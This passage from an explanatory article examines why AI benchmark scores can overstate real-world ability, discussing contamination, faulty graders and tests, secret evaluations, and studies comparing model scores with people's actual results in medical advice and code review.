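| Cut-off at 2 instead of 3 | 1.50 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| Maths compared with the general public | 2.01 | 1.26 | −0.75 |
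| A third task on which both models score −1 | 1.41 | 1.34 | −0.07 |

The third row matters because the published example mixes two kinds of human baseline. The mathematics baseline comes from pupils who had qualified for the contest, and the puzzle baseline from ordinary adults. Most adults would do very badly at the contest, so both models would probably score more than three standard deviations above them, and the formula would cap both at 3.

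The choice of tasks makes the biggest difference. If we add one hypothetical weakness that the newer model hasn't fixed, nearly all the improvement disappears. The index falls in every row, but by between 0.07 and 0.75, so someone could report great progress or almost none by choosing which tests to include.

The cut-off makes little difference here, but it could matter a lot for a model that is far better than people at some task. If Gemini 3 Pro were ten standard deviations above people at a third task, such as translating between rare languages, its index would be 1.06 with the cut-off at 3 and 4.13 without one.

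Researchers have not agreed on a list of tasks either. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, while Morris and colleagues also consider lists of practical skills, one of which has about 14,000 entries. Researchers also have no agreed human baseline. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, uses abilities that well-educated individuals often have. A published index is therefore of little use without its tasks, baseline and cut-off, and indexes that differ in these should not be compared.

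The index also misses unevenness within a task, because it is calculated from benchmark averages that hide it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "local" and "opaque" errors, where a model answers one prompt correctly but gives a confident wrong answer to one that looks almost the same. Researchers also use "jagged" more loosely. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) includes cases where a larger model does worse than a smaller one, or where more reasoning lowers accuracy.

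### What the training text covers

Some of the unevenness probably comes from the text that models learn from. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that a model trained to guess the next word would do better when the right answer was a common piece of text, even on tasks where that should be irrelevant. For example, a model should be better at forming an acronym when the initials spell an everyday word than when they spell a meaningless string, even though the rule is the same.

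Later training reduced this effect but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same research group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. They found that o1 was more accurate than earlier models but still did better on common examples and tasks than on rare ones. It also needed less reasoning for the common ones.

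The text a model is trained on can affect its score on a particular test. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared small models of the same size trained on equal amounts of text from different collections. On easy school science questions, a model trained on educational web pages scored 73.7%, while one trained on a more general collection scored 70.2%. Both collections contained nearly every word in the test, but the word frequencies in the educational pages matched the test more closely. That closer match may have contributed to the higher score, but educational pages presumably also explain more science.

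People can often apply a rule to unfamiliar material. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (2026) compared children, adults and language models on puzzles such as "if a b becomes a c, what does j k become?" (the answer is j l). The researchers then replaced the Latin alphabet with the Greek one, and later with a list of arbitrary symbols. Children and adults easily applied the rule to the new symbols, but the models did not. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

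Adding an irrelevant detail to a familiar problem can make it harder for AI models. In an example from researchers at Apple, cited in The Yale Review's essay, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so the total is 190. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with this kind of distraction. This is probably because textbook problems rarely include numbers that aren't needed, so the models had seen few examples where they should ignore one.

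### Skills that a program can check

Reinforcement learning probably adds to the unevenness, because it favours skills whose results a program can check, such as arithmetic and coding, over skills like planning a wedding. Morris and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may make models more uneven, though they don't test it. Lee and Lee provide some direct evidence. In their experiment, training a small model on mathematics made it less accurate on other tasks.

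Reinforcement learning also depends on what the model could already do. If none of its attempts succeed, there is nothing to reinforce. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that later training can succeed only if the pretrained model gives good answers enough probability. Gaps left by pretraining can therefore persist, while partly learned skills improve quickly.

The type of training can matter more than a model's size. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared 19 open models and found that the type of training accounted for 86% of the variation in their success, while size accounted for 9%. But the researchers limited the basic models to a single token and let the reasoning models write at length, so some of the reasoning models' advantage may have come from their longer answers rather than their training.

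### How text and images reach the model

A model receives text as tokens rather than letters, so spelling can be harder for it than summarising a book. Dreyfuss and Raux mention a well-known case in which ChatGPT miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", although an earlier version had passed an MBA course. A person can count the letters by looking at the word, but a model has to have learned which letters each token contains.

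Many models take in pictures in a similar way. Software divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Those numbers may preserve the general subject of a photograph but lose exact positions or small details, such as whether steam is rising from a particular mug. This loss could help explain why most of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam involved visual perception. That explanation is less certain than the one for letter counting, because a model could also receive enough information about the picture and use it badly.

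### Solving a problem and marking a solution

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that can solve mathematics problems can also mark solutions that have the right final answer but faulty reasoning. They made the faults by removing a necessary fact from the question, deleting a step, shuffling the steps or replacing the argument with a circular one. A model that only solves the problem and compares final answers will miss all of these faults.

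All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also graded solutions well when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. But GPT-5 caught only 51.6% of the solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and o1 caught 25.2%. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 83.4%. In their written reasoning, the models often worked out the answer, found that it matched the solution's, and then overlooked or excused the faults, which suggests why they missed so many.

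Sun and colleagues found further evidence inside four open models. When they replaced the internal signals from a right answer with those from a wrong one, the models often changed their verdict on the reasoning. This fits how developers train reasoning models, since the reward usually depends on the final answer and not on whether each step follows.

In the same study, 195 people solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the faulty solutions, a much smaller gap between the two skills than the models showed. The comparison slightly favours the people, because they worked only on problems from the easier of the two main sources, and the models were worse at marking the harder ones. Some of the faults are also debatable, since a teacher might reasonably let a pupil skip an obvious step, and people did little better than chance when a step was missing. Claude Fable 5 was better at marking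 than the average participant, so its marking is weak mainly in comparison with its own problem-solving.

### How people guess what else a model can do

Uneven ability causes the most trouble when people can't predict it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a model that detects pneumonia on chest scans. The model may do badly on rarer diseases or on scans from a different group of patients, but people may assume it is good at diagnosis in general.

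Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people use a language model's response to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its response to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

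For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A wrong answer about chemistry, for example, lowered their expectations for a question about metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy didn't affect their expectations for arithmetic. Wrong answers changed people's estimates more often than right ones. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* reports that participants predicted other people's performance quite well but were much worse at predicting a language model's.

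Vafa and colleagues give examples of this going wrong with Llama-2 70B, an open Meta model. After it correctly worked out the marginal propensity to consume, an economic quantity, people were more confident that it could do a short piece of arithmetic, but it got that wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football team, then failed on an almost identical question.

A more capable model can produce more errors in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Someone who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all three subjects. If they ask about each equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong. The first model's user sees that it can do only arithmetic, asks it nothing else and gets no wrong answers.

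Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first with 0.569, and the small model Alpaca came last with 0.466. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones, as they might for someone who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392.

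The reversal is the study's best-known result, but it is small. Because the score weights errors so heavily, it almost entirely measures how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong. The figures imply that people gave GPT-4 roughly a 62–63% chance of answering those questions correctly and Alpaca about 61%. The researchers also estimated these expectations with a program trained on the survey, using 500 sampled pairs of questions. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that people misjudge language models than that they misjudge larger ones more.

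### Later experiments

Dreyfuss and Raux reached a similar conclusion about people's expectations with a different design. They used 414 school mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the harder problems. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's success by 3.2 points, about half the 6.5 points by which they lowered their estimate for another person.

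Experience didn't fully correct the mistake. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and after each choice they saw whether it had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did. Each version had fewer than 60 participants, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

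People can also trust a model too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot that was highly accurate overall. Some mistakes were understandable, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which one to buy. Others were just as useless but stranger, such as recommending baby food. After seeing the stranger mistakes, 39% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the understandable ones.

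In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether trust in an AI carries over between unrelated tasks. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task, they adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as fast as they should have according to probability theory.

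Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, because someone who knows nothing about an AI's travel planning could sensibly take its grammar into account. The slow adjustment is a bigger problem, because a mistaken first impression can last through many wrong answers. Neither this study nor Dreyfuss and Raux's compared larger models with smaller ones, so they don't show whether people misjudge larger models more.

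Biswas and colleagues suggest that chatbots could show users how reliable they are at each kind of task. This would have helped the participants in their study, because the AI they used had a fixed accuracy for each task. For a real chatbot, the figures would have to come from benchmarks, and a score for "travel planning" is useful only if the benchmark's tasks resemble the trip the user wants to plan.

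## When a high score overstates ability

A "travel planning" score may have little to do with planning a trip. The degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure is called construct validity. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. The same is true of "reasoning" in a language model.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well AI researchers deal with it. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences down to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. For each paper, one of 29 experts recorded how it defined the ability, where its tasks came from, how it scored the answers and what evidence it gave that the test was valid.

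Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 22% did not define the ability they were measuring, and almost half of the definitions given were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Around 39% used at least some questions because they were easy to obtain, which can subtly skew a test. For example, a school contest that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it may not predict how the model handles larger numbers. Only 16% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53% gave any evidence of validity.

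These percentages are approximate, because two experts who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also stops in 2024 and may miss benchmarks that companies publish themselves.

Bean and colleagues recommend eight checks for anyone who builds a benchmark, and they tried them on GSM8K, the set of school word problems.

| Check | How GSM8K does |
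|---|---|
| Define the ability | Aims to probe informal reasoning through school word problems |
| Measure only that ability | Slips in arithmetic also lower the score |
| Choose representative questions | Varied questions, but no rewordings |
| Explain any reused material | None, since its creators wrote it from scratch |
| Prepare for contamination | No private questions, and models do worse on new problems of the same kind |
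| Use statistics to compare models | Large sample and repeated runs |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
| Justify the test's validity | A comparison with earlier maths sets, but no account of how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. It is less clear how well a high score reflects logical reasoning in general.

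### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. It can happen without cheating, because developers collect vast amounts of text from the web, where people post benchmark questions, solutions and discussions of both.

If a developer publishes its training data, anyone can search it for test questions. Few developers do, so outsiders mostly rely on indirect signs. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tried three methods on six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects.

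The researchers first searched the web for 513 of the questions. For 13.8%, they found both the correct answer and a good part of the wording, so a model could have seen these questions, but the search doesn't show that it did. They then hid one of the wrong options and asked the models to supply it. On average, the models reproduced it word for word 14% of the time, which is hard to do without having seen the question. The headline figure, that models showed signs of having memorised 72.5% of questions, is much less convincing because it also counts cases where a model filled in a single missing word, and language models learn to predict missing words in pretraining.

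The third method was to reword the questions. If a model has memorised a question without understanding it, a new wording should lower its score. Average accuracy fell by 5 points when the researchers paraphrased the questions and by 7 points when they also described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. But they used only 100 questions, and GPT-4o scored 9 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals, so these averages are unreliable.

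*SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of rewording questions on benchmarks of different ages. If models have memorised test questions, rewording should lower scores most on older benchmarks, which have had longer to spread across the web. The study used four benchmarks that ask a model to turn a question in English into a database query: Spider (2018), SParC (2019), CoSQL (2019) and BIRD (2023).

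GPT-5 wrote ten paraphrases of each question. The researchers ranked these by how much their grammatical structure differed from the original's, and used an automatic measure of similarity to remove any whose meaning had changed. Six models, ranging from small ones to Llama 3.1 405B, then wrote queries for the original and paraphrased versions of each question, and a program ran the queries to check the results.

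On Spider, every model lost accuracy even with the mildest paraphrases, and the losses exceeded 10–15 percentage points with the most distant ones. On SParC and CoSQL, the models handled mild rewording but lost accuracy as the paraphrases became more distant. On BIRD, accuracy barely changed at any paraphrase distance.

Memorisation would produce this pattern, but the size of the losses is harder to interpret. People who checked a sample of 100 Spider examples judged a little over 85% of the paraphrases equivalent to the originals, so faulty paraphrases could account for much of the average loss on Spider. They don't explain why the losses grew with distance, because distant paraphrases were no more likely to be faulty than close ones. The benchmarks also differ in more than age, so BIRD may be less sensitive to wording for some other reason.

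A drop in score after rewording doesn't prove memorisation by itself. In an experiment by Faghih and colleagues, all 13 models scored lower on average when GSM8K problems were reworded, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. But when the researchers took the most common result across all the wordings of each problem, GPT-4.1's loss shrank from 4.3 points to 0.4. If the model had memorised only the original wording, it should have failed most of the others. A few awkward or faulty paraphrases are a more likely cause of most of the drop.

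### Practising for the test

Rewording a test question can reveal whether a model remembers particular sentences, but it is worse at detecting what the model has gained from training problems that have the same solution in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the post-training data, then had a Gemini model judge whether the closest matches posed the same task as the test question.

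Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one match, as did 76% of the problems the researchers took from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. Developers filter test questions out of their training data, but the filters mostly look for shared strings of text. None of the methods the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

They also measured how much such matches can raise a score. They wrote four new versions of each question in one half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems. They then trained three small models on a mixture that included these versions and tested the models on the other half. By the end of training, the models scored 10–11 points higher on that unseen half than the same models trained on a mixture without the new versions. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without the new versions had got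 worse.

A student who works through past papers improves at an exam in much the same way, partly by learning the subject and partly by getting used to the exam. Training on reworded MBPP problems also raised Olmo 3's score on another programming benchmark by about 12 points, but training on MuSR problems did not help it on a different set of mysteries. Olmo 3 was barely better than chance on those mysteries, though, so they were a poor test of whether the training carried over. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against using their results to debunk AI progress. They think benchmark gains are real but partly shallow.

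### Irrelevant details, then and now

The kiwi problem comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which tested whether models had learned school mathematics or just the usual test questions. Researchers at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates to vary the names and numbers. In a separate test, adding a single irrelevant clause, like the one about the five small kiwis, cut accuracy by up to 65%.

That figure describes the models of 2024, though people still cite it as a fact about language models in general. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models, most of them newer, on the same 100 problems. One test added plausible but irrelevant sentences, and another added instructions that conflicted with the task. A third added an impossible premise, which the right response would point out. The middle two columns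 of figures give more weight to problems that the additions changed more.

| Model | Original problems | Irrelevant sentences | Conflicting instructions | Impossible premise noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98% | 97% | 87% | 7–8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 95% | 74% | 7–8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 68% | 69% | 7–8% |
| Phi-4 mini | 72% | 73% | 56% | 47% |

Irrelevant sentences badly affected only GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024. When a problem had an impossible premise, nearly all the models did the arithmetic anyway and returned a number. The prompt's request for a final numerical answer may have encouraged this, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same models flagged 92–95% of the problems that lacked essential information.

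None of these four is among today's leading models. *QMFOL* (2026) tested models on logic problems with up to 20 distracting statements, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 lost less accuracy than the others. But in *Lost in the Noise* (2026), reasoning models still did worse when the distracting material was more similar to the question. They also reasoned for longer, apparently because they treated the material as useful.

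### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination and faulty marking have both affected SWE-bench, one of the most widely quoted tests of programming. The original version, from 2023, drew its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. Each task gives the model a report of a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before anyone fixed it. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and nothing else has broken.

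Some of those tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to each task, and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon began reporting scores on it whenever they released a model, though passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a project's maintainers would want the code.

The best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark were at fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that required an unstated detail, such as a particular function name. Other tests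 checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model could solve none of them without inside knowledge, the highest score it could honestly get would be around 84%, so a model at 80.9% would have almost no room to improve.

But some models did seem to have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a correct guess that the project had added this setting around version 4.1.

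OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three other models for what they had memorized about each task. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, sometimes word for word. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

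The audit doesn't show what the scores should have been. OpenAI did not report what share of the tasks each model had memorised or how many points this added. The two problems also affect scores in opposite directions, since leaked solutions raise them and tests that reject correct code lower them.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

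If every broken task were impossible, no model could score much above 70%. So at least ten points of that 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks.

### When the grader is wrong

A bad grading rule can hide almost everything a model knows. Karmakar and Chatterjee describe a scoring program that read only the first character of responses that began with reasoning. It scored four of the five models below 25%, the score expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Models that could not do science would have scored about 25%, so a much lower score strongly suggests that the grader is broken.

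Even a repaired grader can be wrong. The model Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 89.7% with the other prompts. When a program searched its reasoned responses for a final answer, it scored 71.0%, but when the researchers had the model complete each response with a single letter, it scored 89.6%. The program had failed to find answers in responses that repeated themselves until they ran out of space. Anyone who relied on it would have concluded that reasoning lowered the model's score by 19 points, when it made almost no difference.

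Yes-or-no questions can overstate a model's ability. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) asks models to judge whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. A model that leans towards "yes" can score well without solving anything, so the researchers also asked for an example that meets all the conditions, which a program can easily check.

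### Keeping the questions secret

Evaluators can guard against contamination by keeping the questions private or replacing them often. Privacy is hard to maintain once testing starts, because an outside evaluator normally has to send the questions to the company that runs the model and trust the company not to store them. The company could give the evaluator the model instead, but it would risk losing its most valuable property.

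Google DeepMind has tried a way around this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a system that puts the model and the questions together in a secure enclave, a sealed-off computing environment. Cryptographic checks let each side confirm that its material stays private.

OpenMined, the nonprofit that supplied the pilot's software, gives more details in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own unreleased questions, while AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, used unreleased questions from MLCommons, a group that develops benchmarks. The evaluators could not see the model's parameters, and Google could see neither the questions nor the responses.

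The protection depends on how well engineers build the enclave. The security company Trail of Bits audited a different system of this type, which WhatsApp uses for AI features, and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that the system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint that users rely on to verify the software. A cryptographic guarantee covers only what the fingerprint includes, so a malicious insider could have used those settings to run other code without changing the fingerprint. There is no evidence that Google's system has the same flaw.

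A perfect enclave would leave most problems with benchmarks unsolved. It prevents the questions from leaking during a test, but the developer may already have trained the model on very similar ones. Secrecy also doesn't make the questions good. MLCommons acknowledges that the prompts in its AILuminate safety benchmark do not come from real users, and that results vary considerably with the choice of prompts. Secrecy can also make faults harder to find. OpenAI's engineers discovered the broken tests in SWE-bench Verified by reading them, which outsiders can't do with a sealed exam.

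### Could it all be memorisation?

The rewording experiments are evidence that language models' high scores don't come from memorised answers alone. A model that had memorised only the original questions would fail most of the reworded ones, yet average scores mostly fell by between 0 and 15 points. o4-mini still solved about 97% of its school problems when they included irrelevant sentences.

A more careful sceptic could say that models have practised every common type of question so heavily that they can answer without thinking, and that they would fail on a new type. The work on soft contamination gives this some support. Additional benchmark scores can't easily refute it, because most benchmarks consist of familiar types of question.

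New mathematics is much harder to attribute to memorisation or a faulty answer key. Claude could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed before. A forgotten solution to an obscure open problem might be sitting in an old journal, but mathematicians had been looking for this proof since 1859. A faulty answer key could not have inflated the result either, because programs checked every step. The proof no doubt uses methods that appear in the training text, but human mathematicians also rely on methods they have read about, and that doesn't make their new theorems memorised.

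A different doubt is how much of the proof was Claude's own work, since Alpöge guided Claude. That doubt is much weaker for OpenAI's results, which each came from a single prompt.

Freshly written problems provide evidence about more ordinary abilities. A model can't have seen the answer to a question written after its training ended. The questions in Humanity's First Exam were new, and the best models still got nearly all of them right on a single attempt. Because the exam grew out of widely shared mistakes, the models may have trained on similar puzzles. That training could have taught them how to count objects in a picture, but they would still have to work out how many mugs are steaming in a photograph they had never seen.

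## From test conditions to ordinary use

Even a benchmark with new questions and a sound answer key measures a model under particular conditions. The testers choose the model version, how long it can reason, its tools and the prompt. Someone who opens a chatbot on their phone makes almost none of these choices. A high score and a user's complaint about errors can both be accurate, because they describe the model in different circumstances.

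### How conditions change the result

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, settings and effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Testers should put a lot of work into it when they want to know what a model can do, since a careless prompt may hide an ability. To find out what customers will experience, they should use the settings customers get.

The effects can be large. Changing the instructions alone stopped GPT-5-mini from abstaining, time to reason helped models recall stored facts, and web search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard.

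Product names hide some of these differences, since two people who tested "ChatGPT" a few months apart may have tested different models.

The same model can also give different answers in a company's chatbot app and through an application programming interface (API), which lets software developers' own programs send text to the model and receive its response. The answers can differ because the app usually adds instructions that the user never sees, and it may also add web search or links to official information.

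### Medical advice for the public

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmark papers, also led a randomised study at the University of Oxford. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do when they fall ill at home, and measured how much the results depend on the user.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions each scenario might involve.

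Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind the choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

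Working on their own from the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time.

People who used the same models did much worse, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, who used their usual sources, chose the right action about as often and was significantly better at naming conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high.

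### Where the conversations went wrong

The researchers searched the conversations for the conditions that the models had mentioned, which shows roughly where the information got lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

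On average, about 26 percentage points disappeared before the model had suggested anything useful. At least another 34 disappeared between the model's suggestions and the participant's final answer.

Much of the first loss came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

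The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct response and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. One recommended calling a partial American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. In the worst case, two people used very similar words to describe the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

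The second loss arose because people had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

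The fall from 95% to below 35% probably overstates the loss in accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition was relevant, which favours long lists, and participants usually listed only one or two. The models were also asked directly to name conditions, whereas some participants may have cared only about what to do next. Accuracy on that decision, which matters more to a patient, fell by about 12 points, and in the Llama 3 group the difference could be due to chance. But this fall was smaller partly because the models were not very good at the decision even when given all the facts.

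### Why medical benchmarks missed the problem

A developer who tested these models in the usual way would have had little warning of how poorly people would do with them. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, while people who used that model for the matching scenario scored below 20%.

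The researchers then had GPT-4o play the patient as a cheaper substitute for human participants. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. They also varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. The simulated results only weakly predicted real people's choice of action and did not predict their success at naming conditions. A program playing a patient presumably describes symptoms more fully than a worried person does.

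All three models are now old, and current ones would surely do better when tested alone on the scenarios. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether people using the models would also do better. More medical knowledge could do little for the 16 conversations that began with missing information, because the models could already name a relevant condition when given all the details. A model that asked better questions, as a doctor does, might help a great deal. The participants were also describing imagined symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe it better, or might be too frightened to type a careful account.

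### Code that passes the tests

Programming has a similar gap, although the user is an expert. SWE-bench Verified relies on automated tests, but in ordinary open-source work a change also has to satisfy one of the project's maintainers, who decide which contributions to merge.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 such changes. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

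Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so if maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 32%, while about 56% of the models' attempts passed the benchmark's tests. That gap is about 24 percentage points, compared with 35 without the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass.

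Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke a different part of the program or did not fix the original problem. Correct code can also fail the tests because, as OpenAI points out, programmers write them to check one specific change rather than to define what any good solution must do. But in METR's small check of 27 tasks, maintainers found only one where an acceptable fix had failed the tests.

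The comparison put the models at an important disadvantage because each had a single attempt and no chance to respond to criticism, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. It also favored the models in one respect, because the maintainers ignored the absence of new tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems with style and standards. The benchmark score was a fair count of changes that passed the tests, but a poor estimate of how much finished work a project would get from an agent working unsupervised.

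METR also found signs that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the benchmark score, by about 10 points a year. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. The difference in growth rates shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release.

### FrontierCode 2.0

A benchmark can grade code more as a project's maintainer would. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes how Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, tried to do this. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from the projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The main criterion is whether the maintainer would merge the resulting code.

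Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains how grading worked in the version before the current one. An agent received a project and one reported problem, then worked alone. Hidden tests checked the result, and graders applied a maintainer's list of criteria, which covered whether the change solved the problem, left other features intact, built cleanly and followed the project's conventions.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the highest score in its comparison. Even a leading model therefore has a lot of room to improve on this benchmark, whereas the best models had little room left on SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026.

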